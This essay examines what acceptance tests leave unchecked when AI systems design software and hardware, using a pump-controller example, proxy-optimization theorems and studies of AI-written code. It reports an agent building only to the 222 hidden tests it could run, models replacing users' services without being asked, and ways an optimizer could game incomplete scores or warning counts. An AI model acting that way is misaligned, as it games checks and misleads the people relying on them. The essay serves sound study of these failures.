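# What Acceptance Tests Leave Open: Untested Properties of AI-Made Designs and the Influence They Give the Designer

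## What do acceptance tests settle about a design, and what do they leave open?

An acceptance test is a check that a product must pass before a customer pays for it or an operator puts it to use. For example, a software team runs new code against a suite of automated tests, and a water company runs a new pump on a test bench and compares its pressure with the figure in the contract. The product comes from a design, which is a specification detailed enough to build or run from, such as source code, a circuit layout or the drawing of a part. The designer is the person or AI system that produces the design, and the approver is the person who decides whether it gets built or used. Acceptance criteria are the stated tests and limits that a design must meet for approval. Engineers have long worked this way, but AI systems now design software and, more recently, hardware too, which makes it more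 important to ask how much about a design its tests settle and who settles the rest.

### Two controllers that pass

Suppose a water company asks an AI system to design a pump controller, made up of a small computer with its firmware (the program stored in the device), a pressure sensor and a network connection. The controller must hold the water pressure within 5% of its target for 1,000 hours in simulation, draw no more than 10 watts and cost no more than 60 dollars to make. The AI system could deliver either of these designs.

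| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure within 5% for 1,000 simulated hours | yes | yes |
| Power (limit 10 watts) | 8 watts | 6 watts |
| Cost (limit 60 dollars) | 58 dollars | 49 dollars |
| Changing the firmware later | readable source code and an update port | a locked chip, no source code |
| When the pressure sensor fails | a second sensor reveals the fault; the pump stops | the pump runs on the last reading |
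| Outside services | none | sends its log to a cloud company |
| Remote interface | start, stop, read the pressure | runs any program that arrives with the password |

Controllers A and B both pass the acceptance tests, but the results would not show several differences between them. When the water company has to lower its pressure at night some years later, an engineer can change A's firmware in an afternoon, while B has to be taken off the wall. If B's sensor jams, the pump keeps running on a meaningless reading. B also depends on the cloud company staying in business, and its remote interface makes it a small general-purpose computer inside the water company's network, which anyone with the password could use.

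The acceptance set is the set of all designs that would meet the acceptance criteria. In symbols, let D be every design within the designer's reach, and for a design d let p(d) be its largest pressure error, w(d) its power draw and c(d) its cost. The acceptance set is then

S = {d in D : p(d) ≤ 5%, w(d) ≤ 10 watts, c(d) ≤ 60 dollars}.

Latitude is the differences among the designs in S, the set of designs that meet the acceptance criteria. The criteria don't distinguish between these designs, so the designer chooses which one the approver sees. S can be very large. Twenty yes-or-no choices in the firmware that change no test result give 2²⁰ versions, just over a million, and if one of them passes, they all do.

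Researchers have counted the wrong answers that pass tests in one area of software, automated bug repair. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studied programs that generate many small edits, or patches, and keep those that pass a test suite. On real defects from open-source applications, the patches that passed typically outnumbered the correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. For PHP, which had about ten times as many test cases as any other application in the study, the ratio fell to tens to one. These systems are a decade old and made tiny edits, so the exact ratios can't be assumed to hold for current tools. But the results show that a stronger test suite shrinks the acceptance set, and that many wrong patches can pass a weak one.

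The designs in an acceptance set can also differ and all be correct. *BEHAVE* (2026), a paper on AI agents for hardware design, notes that one chip specification may permit several latencies (delays between input and output), and that a checker that requires a single latency can reject valid designs with a better balance of speed, power and chip area.

Latitude comes from what the tests leave unchecked, and it does not give the designer permission to use it. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing the benchmarks that developers use to compare coding systems, sorts unchecked behaviour by its relation to the request. Some of it is stated in the request. Some is unstated, but most AI models supply it anyway, which suggests that it can be inferred from the request. The rest is ambiguous, because the request never mentions it and most models skip it. If the water company's order had required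 readable firmware and no test had checked for it, controller B would have violated the order and still passed the tests.

### How unmeasured properties relate to measured ones

A property is measured if the criteria check it and unmeasured otherwise. A competing property is an unmeasured property that uses the same limited resource as a measured one, so improving one makes the other worse. Detecting a failed sensor is a competing property in Controller A because the second sensor costs money and draws power, and the criteria limit both.

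*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a human employee who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. An employee paid by the piece may produce more pieces of lower quality, or neglect the machines. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding another that competes with it for attention. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when the employer can measure output well.

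The choice of cloud company that receives controller B's log is a free property, meaning one that can vary without changing any test result. Switching to a rival with the same technical interface would leave the pressure, power and cost unchanged. Machine learning has a close analogue. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained models for vision, medicine and language, changing details as slight as the random seed, an arbitrary number used to start training. The models scored equally well on ordinary held-out data but diverged under stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary evaluation misses. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from real conflict, in which good behaviour in use would lower test scores. Without such a conflict, requiring good behaviour need not lower the score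 at all.

Some unmeasured properties improve along with a measured one. A controller that holds the pressure steady avoids sharp surges, which strain pipe joints, so the pressure test also protects the untested joints. Much everyday trust in testing depends on relations like this, which hold for familiar designs but can fail for others. For example, a controller could stay inside the 5% band by opening and shutting a valve many times a second, and the vibration would loosen the joints.

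### A limit to meet or a score to maximize

The water company's criteria are thresholds, so a design gains nothing by passing with a wide margin, and A and B do equally well against the 60-dollar limit. If the company had instead asked for the cheapest controller that holds the pressure, cost would be a score, and A would lose to B. B would in turn lose to some 41-dollar version with even less in it. Competing properties would fall to the lowest level the remaining tests allow, and a theorem on omitted attributes shows how bad that can get. Free properties would stay as open as before because changing them doesn't affect the score, so there would still be a million versions of the cheapest controller.

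A cost threshold gives the designer more latitude than a score that rewards lower cost, and whether that is welcome depends on the designer. The designer may spend the eleven dollars between 49 dollars and the limit on anything. Controller A spends nine of them on failure detection and an update port, but another designer might spend them on a radio that nobody asked for. A threshold also removes the reason to leave out a second sensor to save on parts, much as the fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model removes the reason to sacrifice quality for volume.

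The two kinds of criterion, thresholds and scores, overlap. If the cost limit is set at 41 dollars, the least that anyone can manage, only the cheapest designs pass, just as they would if the lowest cost won. And an approver who accepts any design that scores close to the best leaves a range of nearly equal designs to choose from, which is how D'Amour and colleagues define their set of interchangeable models.

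### Why the list of criteria never ends

A careful approver might add tests, one for a dead sensor and one for network traffic. Each would shrink the acceptance set. But no finite list of tests would settle every property of the design, and carelessness is only a small part of the reason.

Most properties of a design are relations between the design and its surroundings, and there is no natural limit to how much of the surroundings to consider. *What is a design problem?*, an Essence of Software essay that builds on the architect Christopher Alexander's 1964 book on form, gives the example of a wine cork. If the surroundings are just the bottle, the cork has to seal it. If they include the cellar, it also matters whether the cork rots or dries out, and if they include the trees, another material may be better for ecological reasons. The essay also describes the ring/silent switch on the iPhone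 X, which for many users trapped hairs in the gap beside it and pulled them out. Hardly anyone writing requirements for a switch would have thought of that. Alexander advised listing the likeliest misfits between a thing and its surroundings, and the essay adds that most of these are discovered through experience.

Acceptance tests also cover a limited time, so passing a run of 1,000 simulated hours does not guarantee that a design will work in hour 1,001, or with a combination of inputs that never came up.

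People leave other gaps knowingly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect economists' and lawyers' reasons why contracts never cover everything, and most of them also apply to acceptance criteria. Sometimes the parties think of a circumstance, but writing it down and checking it would take more effort than it seems worth. Sometimes no outsider could verify the term. For example, everybody understands "easy for the next engineer to modify" well enough, but it is hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test. Waiting can also be sensible, since the water company will know more about its needs in three years than it does today.

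Human designers have always had latitude. In *The Problem of Design Problems*, the design researcher Kees Dorst argues that hard requirements fix only part of a design problem. A major part takes shape as the designer proposes interpretations and solutions together. In the rest, designers follow their own taste and even supply the standard by which others judge the result. Clients often want designers to have this latitude, and some people would like to hand the choice to a machine. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (2026), which studied pairs of designers working with a language model (an AI system trained on text), a few pairs asked the model to make a design decision for them, without success.

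### What changes when the designer is an AI system

A human engineer considers a handful of candidates, most of them adapted from a design that already works. A new controller keeps the old one's alarm for a dead sensor, for example, whether or not a test checks for it. A strong optimizer, a designer that searches many designs and finds ones scoring near the maximum on its objective, doesn't need to stay close to the old designs. Long and Rinard saw a small version of this problem when they enlarged the space of candidate patches for software defects. The larger space contained correct patches for more defects, but the repair systems often found correct patches for fewer, because testing the extra candidates took time and the systems found wrong patches that passed the tests before they found correct ones.

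The number of designs is also growing. *Design Conductor* (2026) describes an AI agent that built a 1.5 GHz processor able to run Linux, and says a new leading-edge chip usually costs well over 400 million dollars and takes 18 to 36 months. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described an agent that built an accelerator, a chip specialized for running AI models, in 80 hours. Both are the developers' own accounts, and the accelerator ran on a reprogrammable chip, which is a far smaller project than a leading-edge product. Still, an approver who used to study one design for a month may soon have to review several in a week.

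A model that produces many designs can repeat the same habits across them, even when the requests are vague. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that, on underspecified versions of one standard set of programming tasks, ten attempts by the same language model behaved indistinguishably on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model, and that the models often missed the intended meaning altogether. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied a choice similar to that of controller B's cloud account. They gave seven language models 17,014 coding prompts for jobs that call for third-party services. For speech recognition, more than 78% of the resulting programs used Google's service. Some models replaced the service already in a user's code without being asked. Those models date from 2024, and the services they favour may have changed.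 But a model's favourite supplier can end up in every device its users ask it for, rather than in the few dozen that one engineer designs.

Shared habits and duties have mostly kept human latitude within bounds. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not mention vases. A human mover on the same terms would walk round it, because the real contract includes implied terms that courts, reputation and guilt enforce. Current language models are better placed than that robot because they learned from human writing, and they meet many requirements that nobody states. But a habit can give way when no duty backs it. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) tested two commercial coding agents on rebuilding a data table as a reusable library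 for a different web framework. Without access to the researchers' 222 acceptance tests, the agent running on Claude wrote ten or eleven files of its own tests in each of three runs. When it could run the 222 tests but not read them, it passed all of them in all six runs and wrote no tests of its own. Eighteen runs on one task, across both agents, are too few to show how common this is. People cut such corners too, as Holmstrom and Milgrom argued about teachers and factory workers, but a licensed engineer who does so can lose their licence.

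### Tools, agents and the question of approval

In the plain sense, a tool, such as a lathe, does what its user directs, while an agent, such as the machinist, chooses actions for their consequences. Writers on AI often use "agent" more loosely. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, applies it to a language model that can take actions in an environment, such as creating files or downloading software, and observe what changes. Philosophers also have competing definitions.

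If a human approves every design, it is unclear whether the designer has acted on the world. A system that only produces drawings seems to be a tool, since it opens no valves and a person must approve its design before it affects the pump. But that person only chose whether to accept the design, which already included the dead-sensor behaviour, the cloud account and the open interface.

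## What happens to untested properties when the designer optimizes hard?

In a contest for the cheapest pump controller, the winning design would lack the second sensor even if no designer wanted it gone. How many untested properties disappear this way depends on how hard the designer searches and how much the design gains by dropping each one. AI safety researchers have proved some results about this, and there is also a serious argument that hard optimization makes designs safer.

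### A score that omits some attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who uses a robot to change the world but can't list everything they care about. The paper describes a state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person values. For a pump controller, these attributes might be steady pressure, ease of modification and safe behaviour when a sensor dies. The model has five assumptions.

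- The true value U of a state rises whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- All attributes draw on shared resources. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if C ≤ 0.
- Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.
- The robot receives a score that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The robot keeps raising the score until it approaches the highest feasible value.

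All three functions are continuous, so a small change in an attribute makes only a small difference. Under these assumptions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute that the score ignores ends at its floor. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the robot has settled on a state in which some ignored attribute, such as the failure margin, is above its floor.
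2. Lower that attribute slightly. This frees some resources, because every attribute uses them, and the score stays the same.
3. Spend the freed resources on an attribute that the score counts. The new state is still feasible and scores higher.
4. The state in step 1 therefore didn't have the highest score, so the robot can't have settled there.

The proof doesn't depend on the robot's intentions or its method of search. It only needs the search to get to the top.

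Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks content for a website's users. The owner values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Limited attention and screen space keep the sum of the four attributes' squares at or below 100. The owner scores the system only on revenue and engagement, since diversity and well-being are harder to measure. As the system optimized this score, true value rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. Optimizing every other pair of attributes they tried also ended in a loss of true value. If no attribute can go below zero, the best state gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. The highest-scoring state gives revenue and engagement about 7.1 each and the other two nothing, for a total of 14.1.

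The best-known early form of this idea comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In a 2014 discussion on the website Edge, he wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can change "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values" (quoted by the philosopher Sven Neth in *Against Proxy Optimization*). If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell's statement is broader than the theorem because it isn't limited to variables that compete for a resource, but weaker because he wrote "often" and offered no proof.

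The kind of objective also matters. According to *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Russell's claim is likely true when the objective maximizes or minimizes a variable, and less obvious when it sets the variable to an ordinary value. But aiming for an ordinary value can also cause trouble. A score that peaks at a target penalizes every departure from it, so in an uncertain world it rewards holding the variable unusually still. The water company's 5% band avoids this because it only sets a limit. If the company instead scored controllers on their average squared error, taking resources from other uses to reduce the error further would always improve a controller's score.

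### Dividing nine units among three properties

Suppose a designer has nine units of budget to divide among a part's strength, its maintainability (how easily somebody can repair or change it later) and its failure margin (how much can go wrong before it fails dangerously). The part's true value to the customer is

√strength + √maintainability + √failure margin.

Because of the square roots, the first unit spent on a property adds more value than the ninth. No property can go below zero, and the customer tests only strength.

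| Design | Strength | Maintainability | Failure margin | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |
| Strength of 4, the rest shared evenly | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.16 |
| Strength of 4, the rest on maintainability | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.24 |
| Maximum strength | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Strength of 4, the rest unspent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

A customer who asks for the strongest possible part gets the fourth design, as the theorem predicts, and its true value is more than two fifths lower than that of an even split. Most of that loss comes late in the search. If the designer moves units into strength one at a time, taking them equally from the other two properties, the first unit lowers true value by 0.03 and the last by 1.24. A designer with limited skill or time who stops at a strength of 5 delivers a part with a true value of 5.06.

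Moderate optimization can help. Suppose the customer's present part has one unit of each property, which makes it worth 3.00, and leaves six units idle. A designer who puts the idle units into strength raises the value to 4.65. A stronger optimizer also moves the last unit of maintainability and the last unit of failure margin into strength. This raises the strength score from 7 to 9, but the true value falls back to 3.00. A customer who saw only the strength scores would think the part was steadily improving.

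If the customer instead accepts any part with a strength of at least 4, and the designer uses the whole budget, true value can be anything from 3.00 to about 5.16. Every part in that range passes the test, so its value depends on the designer. A designer with an engineer's ordinary habits might spread the other five units across the untested properties and come close to the best possible part. Another might put everything into strength. If the designer doesn't have to use the whole budget on the part, the value can fall to 2.00, with five units left over for something else.

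So maximizing a score pushes competing properties to their extremes whatever the designer intends, while a threshold leaves the result to the designer's habits and aims. But the theorem doesn't apply to free properties. Step 2 of the proof requires that lowering an ignored attribute frees some resources, and switching cloud companies or renaming a firmware variable frees none. Strong optimization therefore doesn't push a free property in any direction. The property ends up wherever the search started, or wherever the designer's habits or preferences put it.

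### How bad the result can get

The harm depends largely on how low the floors are. In a further theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when maximizing an incomplete score can push true value below any chosen level. The floor of an ignored attribute must be low enough, and the feasible states worth at least a given amount must form a compact set. Loosely, compactness means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than that amount.

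Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold when the floors are high, in which case optimization may do no harm. For example, if the customer's present part has only half a unit of each property, that part is worth 2.12, and the maximum-strength part, worth 3.00, is an improvement even though its failure margin is zero. The condition is too strong because it rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, although a proxy can fail under such a measure too.

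Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some ignored property is above its floor today and every feasible design with that property at its floor is worse than what the customer has now. For example, it holds if the customer already has the even split, which is worth 5.20, because the best part with no failure margin is worth 4.24. Together with the first theorem, Actual Balance implies that maximizing the score will eventually leave the customer worse off than doing nothing. The condition requires only a ranking of designs, not exact values.

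As Neth points out, these results describe where optimization ends, not how fast it gets there, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the path. A designer that tries a few hundred variants may never come near the floor. The results also compare designs by their final value, so the customer can't use them to decide when to stop.

Testing the ignored properties raises the minimum level of each that the designer must provide. If the customer in the example also requires one unit each of maintainability and failure margin, the strongest acceptable part has a strength of 7 and is worth 4.65 instead of 3.00. But this works only for properties that the customer has thought of and can measure.

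### Scores that count every attribute but get some of them wrong

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show that scoring all three properties isn't always enough to protect the customer. They imagine researchers who train an AI system until its value function is close to the human one by some standard, then let it optimize the world. They call the system's value function catastrophic if optimizing it ever harder takes human value to its minimum, whatever the starting point and the method of optimization. The function is η-catastrophic if the same process takes human value to some level η or below.

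One of their theorems extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to scores that rise with every attribute people care about and are wrong only in how they trade one attribute against another. When the range of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic score of this kind exists if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling, is worth η or less to people. In the example, the frontier contains every way of spending all nine units, and its least valuable points are the three parts with all nine units in one property, each worth 3.00.

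A customer who counts all three properties but gets one weight slightly wrong can end up with the same part as a customer who ignored two of them. If the customer adds up the properties with equal weight, every part that uses the full budget scores 9, so the even split ties with the maximum-strength part and the designer may deliver either. If the customer weights strength 10% higher, the maximum-strength part scores 9.9 and the even split 9.3, so a strong optimizer delivers the maximum-strength part.

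But Cross and colleagues note that a complete score at least guarantees progress towards the Pareto frontier, so the optimizer wastes no resources. Such a score can lead to the worst outcome only when the feasible states have an unusual shape, in which some state is neither better nor worse than any other in every attribute at once. In the example, a part with nothing in any property is worth zero, and no complete score would lead a strong optimizer to it.

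Cross and colleagues also consider scores that match human judgement almost everywhere. If a world has a finite number of states and people consider none of them perfect, a catastrophic score exists as soon as the standard allows a single disagreement. Their example is a railway junction with two switches, and so four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A faulty score agrees on the first three but gives the collision 1.0.

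The error in the score stays the same, but its effect depends on how strong the search is. Cross and colleagues describe one standard kind of optimizer that multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k × score), where k is the optimizing power. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If all four settings start out equally likely, the probability of a collision is 25% at k = 0, 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and over 99% at k = 50.

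If a score ranked the water company's million firmware versions correctly, except that it put the most dangerous one at the top, it would pass almost any spot check. Cross and colleagues prove that in worlds that vary continuously, a catastrophic score exists however strict the standard of agreement is. They construct one by adding a very thin spike to people's value function at the worst state. A spot check can miss a thin enough spike, but the search eventually finds it.

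Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2021 theorem applies to every score that ignores a competing property. Cross and colleagues prove only that at least one bad score passes the check, and they acknowledge that this doesn't show how likely training is to produce it. They expect the most natural scores that meet a strict standard to fit human values well, and they call the score with the added spikes unnatural. For a customer, ignoring a competing property does predictable damage if the search is strong enough, while a small error in a complete score does damage only if it falls in a bad place. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting the search, for example with quantilizers, which pick from a top share of the options instead of taking the best.

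### Why a more capable designer can do worse

The nine-unit example depends on a limited budget. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without a budget limit. They study an AI system that receives a fixed score for outcomes, knows how its environment works and chooses the course of action with the highest expected score. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests.

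An incompetent agent does the grid little harm, since even writing a change that the utility accepts takes considerable skill. A highly competent agent can reach outcomes that nobody considered when writing the score. Marklund and colleagues assume that most possible outcomes are worth close to nothing to people, and that the present state is worth much more. They prove that, under such conditions, optimizing almost any fixed score leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, unless the score carries an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces useful results, much as the designer in the example did best by using up the idle units and leaving the others alone.

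They measure that information in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. If the water company cared about all twenty open firmware choices, its criteria would need at least twenty more bits to settle them. That is manageable, but there are far more open choices in a real design and in everything it affects.

When several courses of action have the same score, Marklund and colleagues' agent takes the one whose outcome comes first in a fixed list. The list doesn't depend on what people want. The rule is there to keep the mathematics tidy, but it resembles what happens to a free property when the designer has no preference about it.

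Their catastrophe result doesn't transfer directly to a designer who only submits designs for testing. The grid agent both writes and runs the software, so its score depends on what happens in the world. A designer whose score comes entirely from a test bench gains nothing by changing the world beyond the bench, although an approved design may still change it.

### Drexler's case that strong optimization constrains

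In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) writes that for a bounded task, "The stronger the optimization, the stronger the constraints." He argues that people tend to have this backwards, assuming that stronger optimization gives a system wider abilities and so makes it more dangerous. A race car can't carry a load of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record, because designing each to do its own job well ruled out the other's abilities.

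An ability that doesn't help with the task still uses material, memory, computing time or development effort, so a search that penalizes the use of these resources will remove it. Drexler applies this to AI systems themselves, arguing that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route because route planning would take up capacity that translation needs. Developers can strengthen the effect by setting the price of computation in the objective higher than what they actually pay for it.

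The argument also covers dangerous plans, because working out a harmful plan takes information, modelling and search, and a system under strong pressure to be efficient has little of these to spare. Drexler writes that such components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination." A list of tests can't prevent risks that nobody has considered, but Drexler thinks efficiency pressure can, because it acts on everything that doesn't serve the task.

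Drexler's argument requires an objective that is bounded in space, time and scope, so that distant or long-term effects earn no reward. The objective must also penalize resource use and unintended effects that matter to people. He considers these natural conditions for AI systems that perform particular services, and he accepts that bad actors could apply strong optimization to open-ended goals.

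The argument works well against hidden extras that use resources. Suppose a designer adds an unrequested radio that uses two units to the part in the example. If the customer only requires a strength of 4, the designer can include the radio, share out the remaining three units and deliver a part worth 4.45, before counting any harm the radio does. If the customer takes the strongest part on offer, the radio reduces the part's strength by two units, and the part loses to one without a radio. Competition for the lowest price would keep a radio out of the pump controller in the same way.

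But the pressure that removes the radio also removes the failure margin, because both use resources and the score counts neither. The race car, for example, has no room for stowaways or a spare wheel. Neth observes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem requires the score to rise with the attributes it counts, but doesn't require the ignored attributes to be good. The theorem therefore covers unwanted extras as well as wanted safeguards. This supports Drexler's point about extras but contradicts any general claim that optimization makes designs safer.

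Cost pressure also does not constrain properties that cost nothing to vary. Drexler writes that full optimization typically gives a unique maximum value and strongly constrains the system, but many different systems can share that value. Requiring the cheapest possible controller can still leave open how the log file is laid out and when a rarely used routine runs. Some additions are free because parts come in fixed sizes. If the firmware fills 300 kilobytes of a 512-kilobyte memory chip, and the next smaller chip holds 256, another 200 kilobytes of code adds nothing to the price. An objective that penalized every byte would rule out such additions, but two programs of equal length would still tie.

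General abilities are also sometimes cheaper than narrow ones. A mass-produced computer board that runs any program may cost less than a custom circuit that can only start a pump, stop it and report the pressure. So a search for the lowest price could choose an open interface like controller B's, even though the pump needs very few of the interface's abilities. Drexler's vehicles don't raise this problem, because extra seats always add weight to a race car.

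Drexler's main defence is to require that the objective penalize unintended effects. If the water company counted the damage a jammed sensor would cause against each design, the second sensor would survive even a strong search for the lowest price. But sensor failure would then be a measured property, and the company would have to foresee it and everything else that could go wrong. Drexler suggests using AI models that predict human approval, trained on large collections of human opinions, which could cover far more than a written list. These models would probably catch the missing sensor, but they would only approximate human judgement, and a strong optimizer could find designs where the approximation is wrong, as in the railway example.

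Drexler's claim about AI systems has a further problem when the system is the designer. Today's coding and chip-design agents run on general language models, which can translate, write firmware and plan a route. Developers accept the cost of that breadth because they can sell one model for many jobs. Strong pressure to make the controller cheap does not narrow the designer's knowledge, and the designer can still choose among all the designs that tie for the lowest price.

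## Do designs that pass their tests stay maintainable and fit the systems around them?

The theorems don't show how much maintainability real designers give up. Software is the best place to look for evidence, because AI systems already write a lot of it and open-source projects keep a public record of every change. Researchers have asked maintainers to judge AI-written code, checked its structure automatically, and followed it for months after projects accepted it.

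### Code that passed the tests and failed review

People propose edits to an open-source project by submitting a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used measure of AI coding skill, does not include this decision. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, and an AI system solves a problem if its edits pass a set of automated tests.

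In March 2026, researchers published a comparison of the two standards. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply 95 of the 500 problems, reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests much as they would in their ordinary work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and the researchers included them to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. They found this on only one of the 27 problems that the failed pull requests covered.

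Reviewers are inconsistent, so a rejection may reflect the reviewer more than the code. To measure this inconsistency, the researchers mixed in 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its edits accepted would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with about 35 points before it. The standard error of the adjusted gap was 2.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

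The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting an edit: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the last reason is purely about properties the tests don't measure. When an edit passes the tests without solving the problem, the tests have failed to establish the property they were written to measure. The mix of failures changed as models improved. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected many of its additional passing edits for quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

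The researchers also found that the maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores. This is weak evidence, because the difference shrinks to about 4 points, well within the margin of error, if the comparison includes only models that led the field when they came out.

The main caveat is that the models had one attempt, while human contributors usually send a second version when asked for changes. The researchers think better prompting could resolve many of the objections, and they say they aren't claiming a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Unlike in normal work, the maintainers saw old versions of their projects and had no automatic checks. But the researchers told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI edits. The newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the result may not hold for later ones.

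### Checking structure as well as behaviour

Human review is slow and noisy, so another approach is to write tests for the structure of the code. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, built 21 small C++ projects and wrote a request for an ordinary change to each one, without mentioning structure. They then ran hidden functional tests to check whether the code did what was requested, and hidden structural tests to check for signs that the change had kept the project easy to modify, such as reuse of existing code.

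One project contains a function that adds two whole numbers, and the request extends it to other kinds of number in three steps. Of the 23 AI configurations that Zhu and colleagues tested, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each kind. Every copy gives the right answer, so the functional tests pass, but the next kind of number will need another copy. The structural check required a single general version for all kinds.

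The average configuration solved 36.2% of the tasks, meaning it passed both checks. The best two, agents running on GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, each solved 12 of the 21. Zhu and colleagues write that 64 of the 483 results (13.3%) passed the functional tests but failed the structural check, which would be about one in four of the results that passed the functional tests. But their task-by-task table adds up to only 32 such results, which would be closer to one in six. By either count, most failures happened because the code didn't work or didn't compile.

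Configurations scored lowest on dependency control, which is whether each part of a program relies only on the parts it needs. They succeeded in 2 of 46 attempts (4.3%). There were only two such tasks, so the exact figure means little, but all 23 configurations failed the one that tested whether a processing pipeline stayed separate from a particular provider. Configurations also did much worse when requests came in several steps, each building on the last. They solved 20.6% of these tasks, compared with 53.5% of single-step tasks. Multi-step tasks come close to testing maintainability in practice, because a poor choice in the first step makes the third step harder.

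The structural checks are based on Zhu and colleagues' opinion of good structure, and some of their judgments are debatable. For example, four one-line copies of an addition function are easy to read, and the general version would also accept inputs nobody asked for, such as text, which C++ "adds" by joining. Zhu and colleagues also designed each task to make a shortcut tempting, so the failure rates don't show how often AI systems take shortcuts in ordinary work. The agents could read the project's files but not run anything. They still averaged 45.0%, against 28.2% for models without tools, although the two groups differed in other ways too. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.4, were from early 2026.

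### What projects accepted

Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, collected 438 pull requests in which AI agents refactored Python code in real projects, outside any experiment. Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does, usually to make it easier to maintain. The projects merged 322 of the pull requests (73.5%).

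Almukhtar and colleagues ran Pylint, a program that looks for errors and breaches of convention, on each changed file before and after the change. About 24% of the files ended up with more warnings, 20% with fewer, and the rest with the same number. Of the 239 merged pull requests with usable Pylint results, 129 added at least one new warning, and 73 of those also removed old ones. The most common new warnings were minor ones for long lines and missing descriptions of functions. Others pointed to likely errors, such as a variable that the code uses but never defines. A second tool predicted better maintainability for only 15% of the changes and better modularity for under 10%. The rest include changes that made no difference.

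A falling number of warnings can also mislead. Almukhtar and colleagues examined 100 cases from the changes that had removed the most warnings and found that the most frequent operation was deleting code, which may have been a sensible clean-up or a shortcut that removed something useful. Moving a function to another file also made its warnings disappear from the original file without fixing anything. If a project accepted refactorings based on their warning counts, a designer could get changes accepted by moving problems instead of fixing them.

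Almukhtar and colleagues had no comparison group of human refactorings, so their figures can't show whether people would have done better. OpenAI's Codex wrote 321 of the 438 pull requests, so the results mostly describe one product. A high merge rate doesn't show that the code was good, because the rate depends on how carefully people reviewed the code.

### How long AI-written code lasts

Several studies have compared how long merged AI-written and human-written code lasts before somebody changes it, with conflicting results. One found that human-written lines lasted longer than those of every agent it studied. Another found no significant difference overall, but more bug fixes to agents' code. A third found that people changed code from some agents less often than human-written code.

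Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, examined how much of this disagreement comes from the methods. They analysed 854,139 lines of code in 88 different ways. The lines came from 2,802 merged pull requests to 215 open-source projects, with roughly equal numbers of pull requests from agents and people. Their main measure is the hazard ratio, which is the chance that somebody changes a still-unchanged AI-written line at any given moment, divided by the same chance for a human-written line. A ratio below 1 means that AI-written lines last longer.

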